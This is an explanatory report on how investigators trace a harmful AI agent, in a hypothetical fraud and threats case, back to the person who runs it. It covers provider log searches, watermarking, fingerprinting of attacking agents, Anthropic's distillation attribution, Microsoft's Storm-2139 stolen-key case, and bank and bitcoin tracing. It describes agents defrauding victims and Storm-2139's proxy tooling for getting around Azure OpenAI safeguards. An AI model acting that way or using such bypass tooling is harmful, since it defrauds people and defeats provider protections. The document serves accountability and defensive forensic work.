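To plant a marker, investigators need to reach the agent. This is easy when the agent talks to its victims, because a victim can let the police reply in their place. When the agent chooses its own targets, investigators have to guess where it will go next, leave markers there, and log when the agent reads them. A scraper that visits the same page every hour is much easier to catch this way than an agent that attacks a different company each time. Chocron and colleagues have not fully tested this kind of placement. In July, Hugging Face might have been able to plant a string in data that the intruders were reading and ask providers to search for it, instead of waiting for OpenAI to find the connection.

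The provider also has to keep logs for long enough and be willing to search them. Searching looks practical, since the time for an exact-text search grew in proportion to the number of sessions in tests on up to 13,000 sessions. The protocol can't trace an agent whose principal hosts the model themselves, but it can work if the principal rents a downloadable model from a hosting company that keeps logs.

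Current procedures do not fit such searches well. OpenAI's government data request policy (2025) requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but a marker search is meant to find that account. OpenAI already had this requirement when it apparently complied with the ChatGPT warrant, so it may accept as identification text that only one account could contain. A list of features that matches 200 accounts is a much harder case. Private claimants face a similar obstacle, since OpenAI asks in *Civil user data requests* for details such as an email address and warns that a name or IP address alone may not be enough.

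The protocol also relies on the provider not telling the principal about the search. But OpenAI's policy is to notify users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids notice or the case is exceptional, such as when someone has compromised the account. The police may therefore need a court order that prevents the provider from warning the account holder. In the meantime, they can ask OpenAI to preserve the account's data for 90 days.

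In the United States, the police probably need a warrant to get the text of the matching sessions. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses count as the contents of electronic communications, which have strong legal protection. Under its own policy, OpenAI also requires a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over content.

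It is less clear whether a court may authorise a search through everyone's sessions to find one person. The closest comparison is a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from a third party. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Court left the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant in that case was reasonable. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn expected any decision to lead to further litigation over how it applied to AI companies.

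Pfefferkorn also describes how quickly these requests can multiply. Once Google started complying with geofence warrants, they grew to over a quarter of the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. If AI providers did the same with their session logs, the marker protocol would stop working.

### Why watermarks and fingerprints usually stop at the model

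A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output, which a provider typically creates by making the model slightly favour certain words. Software designed to detect the pattern can later identify the text. Chocron and colleagues argue that a watermark proves at best which model wrote a message, not which customer was using it. This is true of ordinary watermarks, which show only whether the pattern is present and, as *HiMark* (2026) notes, cannot carry a user's identity.

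Newer, multi-bit watermarks can contain a message, such as an account number. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) tested messages of up to 64 bits. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) reports an 89.8% match rate for 32-bit messages in 200 tokens of text, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method. Thirty-two bits are enough to number about 4.3 billion accounts. A provider that used such a watermark could read the account number from a threatening email without anyone reaching the agent first.

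The provider would have to mark everything its model writes in advance, though, and 200 tokens is about 150 English words, longer than most text messages. A bank transfer contains no prose to mark. A misread number could also point to the wrong customer. If a provider gave 10 million customers random 32-bit numbers, a random misreading would match a real customer about 0.2% of the time. If it numbered them consecutively, a single wrong bit could easily turn one customer's number into another's. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which presents another such method, warns against using a watermark as the only evidence in high-stakes cases and recommends encrypting or anonymising the messages to protect users' privacy.

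Fingerprinting identifies a model from its behaviour. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offered fake credentials to attacking agents. To get the credentials, an agent had to name the model it was using and write short texts, such as a record of a planned change. On two decoys, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. Most of this accuracy came from agents giving their model's name, since writing style alone identified the model in only 36% to 54% of runs. In a separate experiment, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) an agent was using in 92% of cases.

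Pasquini and colleagues say they aim to identify what is attacking rather than who. Many customers share a model, so its name doesn't lead to an account. But the name can suggest which provider to ask first, and searching one provider produces fewer innocent matches than searching five. Identifying the model helps less if it is downloadable, because many companies may host it. This approach would also have helped less with the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model and nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its writing to compare.

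## How Anthropic and Microsoft traced fraudulent accounts and stolen API keys

If the police trace the threats back to Mara's provider account, what they can learn next depends on the records the provider has kept about it. Providers also search these records for their own reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had linked about 24,000 fake accounts to three Chinese AI companies. In 2024, Microsoft discovered that strangers were using its customers' API keys, and it later named four people in a lawsuit.

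### What a provider can look up

A provider normally has a customer's name, email address and payment details, and the network addresses that requests come from. Each request also carries a key or another identifier that the provider uses to determine whom to bill. The provider may also keep the prompts and outputs, but often deletes them within weeks.

Anthropic usually stores API customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but keeps them longer if it needs them to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against people who allegedly misused its Azure OpenAI service gives the same limit for that service. Police who plant a marker therefore have about a month to get a provider to search for it.

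Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that some customers have zero data retention, which means the company does not store their prompts or responses after answering a request. If Mara had this arrangement, a search on Monday would find no text from the weekend, though her name and payment details should still be on file. Microsoft similarly lets approved customers switch off storage. But Anthropic now requires customers to turn retention on before they can use certain designated models. When its Compliance API captures transcripts of business customers' sessions in apps such as Claude Code, they are kept for six years by default.

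The value of a name on an account depends on how well the provider checked it. Microsoft requires Azure customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and in February 2025 it offered Azure OpenAI only to customers who met its eligibility criteria. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for schools, security researchers and startups, and it has tightened its checks on those routes. But even a perfect check at sign-up wouldn't identify someone using a stolen key, because the thief acts under the verified customer's identity.

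American police need at least a subpoena to get a customer's name from OpenAI, and a warrant, which is harder to obtain, to get prompts. Police elsewhere may have to go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments. That can easily take longer than a month, so it helps that OpenAI will extend its 90-day preservation of an account's data by another 90 days if the police ask in time. Anthropic encourages the authorities to ask the customer directly where possible. This makes sense when the customer is a company whose key was stolen, but it would warn a customer who is running a harmful agent on purpose.

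Reports by OpenAI and Anthropic show how many government requests they received in the second half of 2025 and how many led them to hand over data:

| Type of request | OpenAI received | OpenAI gave data | Anthropic received | Anthropic gave data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Account details | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Prompts and outputs | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 146 requests that got account details from OpenAI covered 307 accounts, or about two each. This suggests that the police mostly ask about a few accounts they have already identified. The number of requests is growing quickly, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

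### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts to three companies

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating Anthropic's terms by distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 700 each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers.

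| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic gives for the link to the company |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic had to show that separate accounts belonged together before it could accuse a company. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. Anthropic thinks this was load balancing, in which software spreads a large job over many accounts to finish it faster and avoid detection. For example, 40 unrelated customers would be very unlikely to start work in the same second, divide one list of questions between them without repeating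 any, and all stop when the list runs out.

The content of the prompts also helped, but only when many were viewed together. Anthropic published an approximation of one, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any office worker might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

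These clues can show that someone was coordinating the accounts, but not who. A reseller that pays for thousands of accounts with a few cards and spreads its customers' requests across them would leave the same traces. To name the companies, Anthropic relied mainly on request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, but it doesn't say which metadata. A username in the requests that matched one on a Moonshot manager's public profile, for example, would be strong evidence, because people do forget to remove such things. But the sender's own software writes some kinds of metadata, so an outsider could fake them.

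It seems unlikely that anyone faked 13 million exchanges to frame MiniMax. The link from an agent or account to its principal is more doubtful, especially in the much smaller DeepSeek campaign. Metadata that identifies a researcher doesn't show whether the company told that researcher to run the campaign. The synchronised accounts and shared payments make it less plausible that the researcher acted without the company's instruction, but they don't rule it out.

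Timing also supports the attribution to MiniMax. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the accounts' traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This shows that someone was managing the accounts closely, but it is weaker evidence of who, since many heavy users of Claude would want to switch quickly to a better model.

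In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. How strongly this supports Anthropic's attribution depends on how those companies recognised the actors. If another provider found different accounts and traced them to Moonshot through its own payment records, that would be close to independent confirmation. But a provider that searched for network addresses supplied by Anthropic would have repeated any mistake Anthropic had made. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so either is possible.

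Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. Its post contains no account records, network addresses, examples of the metadata or estimate of how often its methods link the wrong accounts. The companies and authorities that received its indicators may be able to check more. Other readers have to rely on Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and argues in the same post for restricting exports of AI chips.

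### Unrelated customers in the same accounts

The three companies reached Claude through resellers, which Anthropic calls proxy services. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Suppose one of these accounts sends 100 requests for distillation and 600 from a student, a small design firm and Mara's agent. The provider sees one customer with one payment method. Anthropic could correctly conclude that the account took part in a distillation campaign, but not that the AI company wrote Mara's threats. The student and the design firm would also lose access when the account closed. They may have broken Anthropic's rules by buying from the reseller, perhaps unknowingly, but they had nothing to do with the distillation or the threats.

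The mixing of the companies' requests with everyone else's also affects Anthropic's figures. Anthropic doesn't say how it separated the two when it counted the 16 million exchanges, or whether the reseller's 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000.

Anthropic bans far more accounts than the police ask about. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans are about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because many people with fraudulent accounts won't appeal, and some innocent people won't either. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The true number is probably much lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal.

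### Storm-2139: from a stolen key to named people

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. The keys were for Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers, and belonged to businesses that included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The images came from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft concluded that a group it calls Storm-2139 had stolen the keys and was selling access to them. People typed these image requests, including requests for sexual images of celebrities, but an agent with a stolen key would leave much the same records.

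Microsoft's system records each prompt under the customer whose API key was used, even if someone else sent it. The billing record therefore correctly showed whose key was used, but that customer was a victim of the theft. The thieves also used up credit in the victims' accounts, so the victims paid for the images.

Microsoft's standard procedure could have made this worse. Its contract makes customers responsible for any use of the service that breaks the agreement. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, usually gives them a chance to explain, and may suspend them if the abuse is severe or continues. A company whose key has leaked needs that chance to say that it doesn't make such images and to check who had the key. Suspending the account first would have punished the victim and left investigators with less information. In this case, Microsoft cancelled and replaced the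 stolen credentials.

Microsoft still had to find out who was using the keys, and the group's software made that hard. A user's request took this route:

1. The user typed a description into de3u, a program that ran on their own computer and produced requests that looked like a legitimate customer's.
2. De3u sent the request to a reverse proxy, a server that stands between users and a service so that they never contact each other directly.
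3. The proxy forwarded the request, with a stolen key, through a tunnel run by the internet company Cloudflare to Azure.
4. Azure made the image, and the proxy saved a copy on a rented Amazon server in Virginia before sending it to the user.

Azure's records would therefore lead to the key's owner or the proxy, but not directly to the person who typed the description. The proxy logged prompts, so its records were a better place to look for individual users. The software could also replace the label that identified an image as coming from Azure OpenAI with one of its own, which would have made it harder to trace the image back to Microsoft.

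The group distributed the de3u tool through a web page and kept its source code in a GitHub repository under the name "notfiz". Microsoft linked both to someone who called themselves Fiz. The company also found versions of the proxy software in other repositories, including one belonging to "cg-dot", and connected a domain in the proxy network to a person in Austria.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on and redirect its traffic to a server where Microsoft could analyse it. Microsoft also won the right to demand evidence earlier than usual and to have records preserved at companies that hosted the group's systems, so it could seek evidence beyond what any provider's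 own logs would contain.

The seizure also prompted members of the group to talk. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* shows an anonymous post claiming that Fiz had leaked a real first name on two coding sites, and another linking to a LinkedIn profile with that name. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One email named "Drago", and another described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

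This is weak evidence on its own. The people who sent the emails may have wanted to protect themselves, and anyone can post a link to a stranger's LinkedIn profile. The profile Microsoft published had no followers and a picture of a flower. Microsoft says it identified people through its investigation and the evidence it obtained in the lawsuit. That evidence may be much stronger. A reader can follow the trail from the stolen keys to the aliases fairly well, but Microsoft's complaint does not explain how each alias led to a legal name.

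On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. To avoid complicating a possible criminal case, it dropped its claims against a person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again. It also withheld the name of someone in Florida and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in the US and abroad.

Microsoft's complaint makes different accusations against different defendants. Microsoft accuses cg-dot of supplying software for getting around its protections, but not of accessing Azure without permission. cg-dot's version of the proxy was for Google's cloud, apparently with stolen Google keys. Microsoft also distinguishes four users who made harmful images from three who used stolen keys to get into the service but did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules.

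Microsoft was less sure how the group got the keys. It said in its complaint that the precise method was unknown, but in its announcement that the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources. The method affects how to treat the keys' owners. If a company published its key by accident, it can prevent a repeat by handling keys more carefully, but if an intruder is in its systems, the replacement key may be stolen too.

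The named people may never have had to answer the allegations in court. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases through June 2026, reports that the company seized the group's domains and cut off its income. It mentions no judgment or arrest for this case, though it reports arrests or prison sentences in two others. The seizure stopped some of the harm even if Microsoft named the wrong people.

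*Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes later agent-driven attacks on Azure through compromised service principals, which are Azure's identities for software. The attackers explored the victims' systems, deleted resources and tried to get more credentials. As with a stolen API key, an investigator who checked only whose identity was used would blame the victim.

### One actor with many accounts, or one account with many actors

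Anthropic would have missed the campaigns if it had treated the thousands of accounts behind them as separate small customers. Microsoft had to distinguish the people using stolen API keys from the companies that owned the accounts, or it would have blamed those companies for activity that followed the leak of their keys.

Looking for more connections helps with Anthropic's problem, but it can create new errors. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs:

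$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 999{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{11}$$

Among a million accounts, a clue that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a billion produces about 500 false links. One of these can be enough to pull an innocent account into a group of thousands. The danger is greater when investigators follow a chain, because each connection adds uncertainty. For example, one account may share a card with a second, which shares a network address with a third. Universities, shared offices and resellers are especially likely to cause false links because they give unrelated people the same address or payment method.

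When a key is stolen, investigators instead need to separate the thief's requests from the owner's within one account. They can ask the owner which requests he or she made, then look for a date when new network addresses, unfamiliar software or a different kind of prompt first appeared. This works less well for a proxy with thousands of users, because those users may all reach the provider from the same address. It also depends on the owner's honesty, since Mara could claim that someone had stolen her key when she had sent the threats herself.

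Fraudulent accounts and stolen keys also call for different responses. Banning one fake account does little if its operator has thousands more, so a provider has to act against the whole group, and should first check each account's link to it. If a key was stolen, the provider can cancel it and leave the account open, as Hugging Face did with its users' tokens. If the provider isn't sure whether the account is fake or the key was stolen, cancelling the key is the safer first step.

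### What resellers, cloud platforms and self-hosted models hide

When an agent calls a model through a reseller, the provider can still read the prompts, but the reseller may be the only one who knows who sent them. A legitimate reseller can identify the customer in response to a court order, but one that runs 20,000 fraudulent accounts may have kept no useful records or taken payment in a form that doesn't identify the payer.

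When people use a model through a cloud platform, the records may be held by the cloud company, which police might not think to ask. When customers use designated Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic leaves the retained data with Amazon or Google. In the Storm-2139 case, the model was OpenAI's but the misuse showed up in Microsoft's systems. Police who recognise a model's style and go straight to its developer may therefore be told, truthfully, that it has no matching record. Anthropic says the resellers used by the three Chinese companies spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, so a single company's logs might have shown only part of a campaign.

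A self-hosted open model has no provider account for investigators to find, although a principal who rents the computers leaves a name and a payment record with the hosting company. Otherwise, investigators have to start from the services the agent used or the money it moved.

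## Finding every bank account and crypto wallet a suspect uses

When the police know a suspect's name but not where that person keeps money, they can ask thousands of banks at once. Banks have to check who opens an account, so a search by name can find accounts the police didn't know about. Crypto wallets need a different approach, because anyone can create one without giving a name. But Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies make every payment public, so investigators can start from one payment and trace others connected to it.

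### How the US search works

The American search is named after section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, runs it. As the country's financial intelligence unit, FinCEN receives banks' reports of suspicious activity and passes leads to investigators.

Federal, state and local law enforcement, agencies from the European Union, and FinCEN itself may request the search, according to FinCEN's fact sheet (2025). The requesting agency must certify that it has credible evidence for reasonably suspecting everyone it names of terrorism or money laundering. In a money laundering case, it must also certify that the matter is significant and that it couldn't find the information by ordinary methods, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions*.

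Mara's case would probably fail that test because £4,000 is a small sum, even though moving the proceeds of fraud can be money laundering. Suppose instead that she lives in the United States and her agent took $4 million from 20,000 customers.

The agency sends FinCEN Mara's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, so that banks can distinguish her from people with similar names. FinCEN posts new requests on a secure website every two weeks and alerts a contact at each bank. Each bank looks for any account Mara has now or had in the previous 12 months, and for any transaction in the previous six months that isn't linked to an account, such as a money transfer she paid for in cash. The bank has two weeks to report a match, and doesn't reply if it finds nothing. If a request just misses one posting, the last answers could therefore take almost four weeks to arrive.

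The program is growing quickly. FinCEN processed 8,125 requests between late 2002 and 2 September 2025, 7,239 about money laundering and 886 about terrorism. By 15 September 2026 the total was 9,403, according to the ABA Banking Journal, so roughly one in seven of all requests came in just over a year.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations that year. The 13,887 financial institutions in the program returned 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. If every institution searched for every subject, they ran about 96 million searches, and about one in 1,500 found a match.

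These figures are hard to reconcile with FinCEN's own estimate, which expects an institution to spend about 39 hours a year on the searches, assuming roughly 580 subjects at four minutes each. At that rate, 6,883 subjects would take about 459 hours. FinCEN may be counting requests differently in the two documents, and software does most of the searching. But if 6,883 is right, bank staff have either much more work than FinCEN assumes or much less time to check each possible match. Several organisations that commented on the program complained of false matches and asked for more identifying details.

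### Why a match is only a lead

The agency learns from a match that a particular bank has, or recently had, business with someone who fits Mara's details. The regulation behind the search, *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* in the eCFR, provides for banks to report account numbers and the identifying details the customer gave. But according to FinCEN, banks in practice reply by ticking a box next to the subject's name.

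Neither kind of reply includes a bank statement. To get one, the agency needs a subpoena or another legal order and must meet the legal standard for it. The statements may show a payment to the bulk-messaging firm, and the bank's login records may show whether the payment came from Mara's phone or from a rented server. Until the agency has these records, it knows that Mara has an account but has no evidence that the agent used it.

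A bank that finds a match does not have to freeze or close the account, but it may consider the request when deciding whether to keep the customer. It must not reveal that FinCEN asked. So a customer whom the police named by mistake could lose an account and never find out why.

### What a search by name misses

An AI agent has no date of birth or Social Security number for the police to send to FinCEN, so they can only search for the person or company they suspect of running it. The results show that suspect's finances rather than the agent's.

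Suppose Mara's agent collected money through three accounts: her current account, one belonging to her employer, and one that a student had sold online. The search for Mara's name would turn out like this:

| Account | Holder | Did the agent use it? | Does the search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | Mara | Yes | Yes |
| Savings account | Mara | No | Yes |
| Joint account | Mara and her brother | No | Yes |
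| Account closed eight months ago | Mara | No | Yes |
| Customer refunds account | Her employer | Yes | No |
| Account sold online | A student | Yes | No |

The search found four accounts, but the agent used only one of them, a precision of 25%. The search missed two other accounts that the agent used, so its true-positive rate was 33%. FinCEN's system worked correctly, since the police asked for Mara's accounts and got them. But it would be a mistake to treat all four as the agent's and freeze them, which would also cut off her brother.

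If a stranger had stolen Mara's bank login, the result would be even less useful, because the police would learn about a fraud victim's savings and joint account but nothing about the thief. They could find the student's account only by following the money out of an account they already knew about, or by waiting for a bank to notice something odd.

### Reports that start from an account

Banks look for unusual account activity, and in the United States they must tell FinCEN about it in suspicious activity reports. Activity alone can trigger a report, even when the account is in a stranger's name. For example, the student's bank might notice that an account that normally receives a small monthly wage has taken in hundreds of payments of exactly $200 and sent the money straight out again. The bank can report this without knowing anything about Mara or an AI agent.

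Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. Through a FinCEN tool, 464 agencies can search these and other reports, such as those on cash transactions above $10,000. Investigators ran more than 63.9 million searches that year, including searches by federal partners that have the data in their own systems. A detective who looks up the student's name may find the report the bank filed.

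Filings turn up in far more investigations than they start. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had at least one filing connected with the main subject. But many people have a filing because they deposited a lot of cash, and a detective may find it long after the case began. Only 11.7% of the branch's investigations started from a filing. Nine in ten of those came from a suspicious activity report, so such reports started about one investigation in ten.

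Section 314(b) of the same law also lets banks voluntarily share information directly with each other, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), FinCEN's June 2026 guidance allows them to share network addresses, logins from places far apart, and sets of accounts with similar identifying information, all in real time. This works much better for tracing an AI agent than a search by name. If one rented server logs in to Mara's account at one bank and the student's at another, the banks can discover the connection only by sharing what they know.

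A shared network address is still only a clue, because a legitimate budgeting app might log in to thousands of people's accounts from a few addresses. The banks would have stronger evidence if the two accounts also received the same unusual payments or sent money to the same place.

### Europe's account registers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* (2024) requires every member state to have a central register of accounts or a system that retrieves the same information automatically. Each country's financial intelligence unit can search it immediately, without having to ask each bank.

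The register covers bank and payment accounts, securities accounts, safe-deposit boxes, and crypto accounts that a financial institution holds for a customer. Investigators can search by account number or by the name of the account holder, anyone acting on the holder's behalf, or the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls a company or its assets). An account stays in the register for five years after it closes, whereas American banks normally look back 12 months.

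This would help with part of Mara's case. If the agent had collected money through a company she owned, a search for her as beneficial owner should find the company's account too. The register also links virtual account numbers to the ordinary accounts that receive their payments. If an agent gave each of its 20,000 victims a different virtual number, the register would show that all the numbers led to the same account.

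But it would not help with the student's account unless the police already had its number. The field for people who act on the holder's behalf doesn't solve this either, because it lists only representatives the bank has recorded, and an agent that logs in with Mara's password looks to the bank like Mara.

The registers also contain no transactions, so an investigator first learns only that an account exists, as in the United States. *Following the money* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) describes account identification and access to payment records as separate steps. The investigator still has to get the payment records through the applicable legal channel.

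The police can use the registers for serious crimes, but only case by case. For each search, a log must record the name of the authority and an identifier for the official who made it. These logs should make it possible to catch an official who looks up a neighbour or a former partner. But the European Commission's *On the implementation of Directive (EU) 2019/1153* (2026) identifies a weakness in two instances, where the authorities that search the register keep the logs themselves instead of leaving this to the body that runs it.

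For now, national police can directly search only their own country's register. The Commission must connect the registers through a system called BARIS by 10 July 2029. *New Directive* (Wahl, 2024) explains that designated police and other authorities will then be able to search across borders. Huertas and colleagues warn that a connected system can spread errors and unsupported associations further and faster. If German police wrongly conclude that Mara runs the agent, a single search could bring up her accounts in every member state.

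Investigations across borders are much slower today. Europol, the EU's police agency, made more than 160 requests for bank and financial information in 2023 and 2024. It received answers to about 75% of them, with an average delay of 50 days. When one country uses a European Investigation Order to get evidence from another, the second country can take up to 30 days just to recognize the order. Criminals, the Commission notes, can move money across a border in seconds.

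### Asking another country's financial intelligence unit

Financial intelligence units also exchange information through the Egmont Group, a worldwide network that FinCEN says had 182 members in fiscal 2025. If Mara's statements show a transfer to a bank in Singapore, the American investigators can ask FinCEN to contact its counterpart there. That unit may be able to find out who owns the receiving account and whether a local bank has reported it.

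FinCEN sent 539 requests to foreign financial intelligence units that year and received 1,131 from them. It also received 888 disclosures that foreign units volunteered, and made 359. A foreign unit may therefore pass on a lead before anyone in the United States knows there is a case.

The Egmont Group (2025) tells financial intelligence units to avoid fishing expeditions and ask only for what they need. "Find every account this AI agent uses" would be a poor request because the foreign unit has nothing to search for. It could start looking if the request included an account number, the date of a transfer and an explanation of why the money looks criminal. The Egmont Group also suggests that a unit that can't answer within 30 days consider sending an interim reply.

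The police may not be able to use information from a financial intelligence unit in court. The unit that supplies it can restrict how others use it, and several European police agencies told the Commission that being limited to "intelligence purposes only" seriously hindered them. The Egmont Group therefore advises units to ask in advance for consent to pass urgent information to the police. The group can also punish leaks. According to a statement reposted by the AMLP Forum, it suspended Colombia's unit from its secure network over the unauthorised disclosure of another member's information.

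### Grouping bitcoin addresses

None of these searches will find a crypto wallet that Mara or her agent keeps on their own computer, because no financial institution holds it. Investigators have to find it by tracing payments to or from it.

A bitcoin address works somewhat like an account number. Each address has a private key, a secret string that authorises spending from it. Wallet software can create new addresses instantly, so an agent might use hundreds with no obvious connection. But a single transaction can spend money from several addresses, and it needs a valid signature for each. Analysts therefore usually apply the shared-input rule, which assumes that the same person or organisation controls all the addresses a transaction spends from.

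Suppose one of the agent's victims paid in bitcoin to address A, and that the public record contains these three transactions:

| Transaction | Spends from | Sends money to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | The bulk-messaging firm |
| 2 | B and C | Two new addresses |
| 3 | C and D | Address X, at a crypto exchange |

Transaction 1 puts addresses A and B in one group. B appears again in transaction 2, which adds C, and C appears again in transaction 3, which adds D. The analyst started with one address and now has four, even though A and D never appear in the same transaction.

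The rule fails when strangers build a transaction together. In a CoinJoin, several people combine their payments to make it harder to see who paid whom, and each signs only for their own addresses. Suppose transaction 2 was a CoinJoin between the agent, which controls B, and a nurse, who controls C. Then A and B belong to the agent, and C and D belong to the nurse. In transaction 3, the nurse moved her savings to her exchange account. An analyst who misses the CoinJoin will conclude that the agent's money went to that account, and the exchange will correctly name the nurse as its owner.

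If the agent's group already had 50 addresses and the nurse's had 300, this one incorrect link would merge them into a single group of 350. Analysts can recognise many CoinJoins because they pay out several identical amounts, but some joint transactions look just like ordinary payments.

Analysts also use a riskier rule based on change. A bitcoin transaction usually sends any leftover money back to the payer, often at a new address, and the analyst tries to guess which address received it. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) report in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* that their first version of the rule mistakenly put the Mt. Gox exchange and Silk Road, an illegal drug market, in a single group of 1.6 million addresses. They had to make the rule much more cautious.

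On Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency network, an ordinary transaction has only one sender, so the shared-input rule can't group addresses. Analysts have to rely on other patterns, such as one address paying the transaction fees of many others.

### Putting a name to a group

A group of addresses is anonymous until someone links it to a person, usually through an exchange. Exchanges trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and in many countries they must check their customers' identities. They typically give each customer a separate deposit address. If the analyst recognises X as one of these, the police can use a legal order to ask the exchange which customer it belongs to.

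The answer identifies who received the money, who may not be the person who sent it. Even if there was no CoinJoin and the agent controlled all four addresses, X could be Mara's own exchange account or belong to a man who sold her a second-hand laptop. Fifty deposits over six months would be stronger evidence that she controls the account than a single deposit. The exchange's login records and the bank account linked to X would also help.

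The public trail of payments normally ends at an exchange, because exchanges pool their customers' money. If a customer deposits coins and makes a withdrawal an hour later, the withdrawal may come from a different address and contain none of the same coins. Only the exchange's internal records can show which customer made it. Several EU countries told the European Commission that crypto firms based outside the EU but serving customers inside it had failed to reply to police requests. In those cases, police may be able to trace the payments in detail but not identify the customer.

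### United States v. Sterlingov

Lawyers argued over the reliability of these methods in *United States v. Sterlingov*, a case in the federal court in Washington, D.C. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that pooled users' bitcoin to hide where it came from. They relied partly on Reactor, a program from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, to identify the service's addresses. Reactor combined the shared-input rule with rules about patterns of behaviour and with information from other sources.

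The government presented the software's groupings as reliable enough for expert witnesses to use in front of a jury. Sterlingov's lawyers called them junk science. At a hearing in June 2023, Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis testified that she wasn't aware of scientific evidence for the software's accuracy, and she could not give its false positive or false negative rates. She called its approach conservative, meaning that it errs toward leaving addresses out of a group rather than wrongly including them.

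Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. He accepted that the shared-input method was well established and gave weight to investigators' experience of confirming the software's results by other means. The defence could still raise the lack of a known error rate before the jury. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and the judge sentenced him that November to twelve and a half years in prison. His lawyers said after the verdict that they would appeal.

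The ruling is only limited evidence that the method is accurate. A judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence asks whether the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and a method can pass that test without anyone having measured how often it is wrong. Investigators' experience is also evidence, but it comes mainly from the groups of addresses they chose to pursue. If the software wrongly put a nurse's address in a group and nobody investigated her, nobody would discover the mistake.

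Grouping addresses could show which ones belonged to Bitcoin Fog and that money had passed between them and Sterlingov's accounts. But any customer would have left a similar trail, and his defence was that he had been a customer. To show that he ran the service, prosecutors needed other evidence, including financial records that they said connected him to the payment for the site's internet domain.

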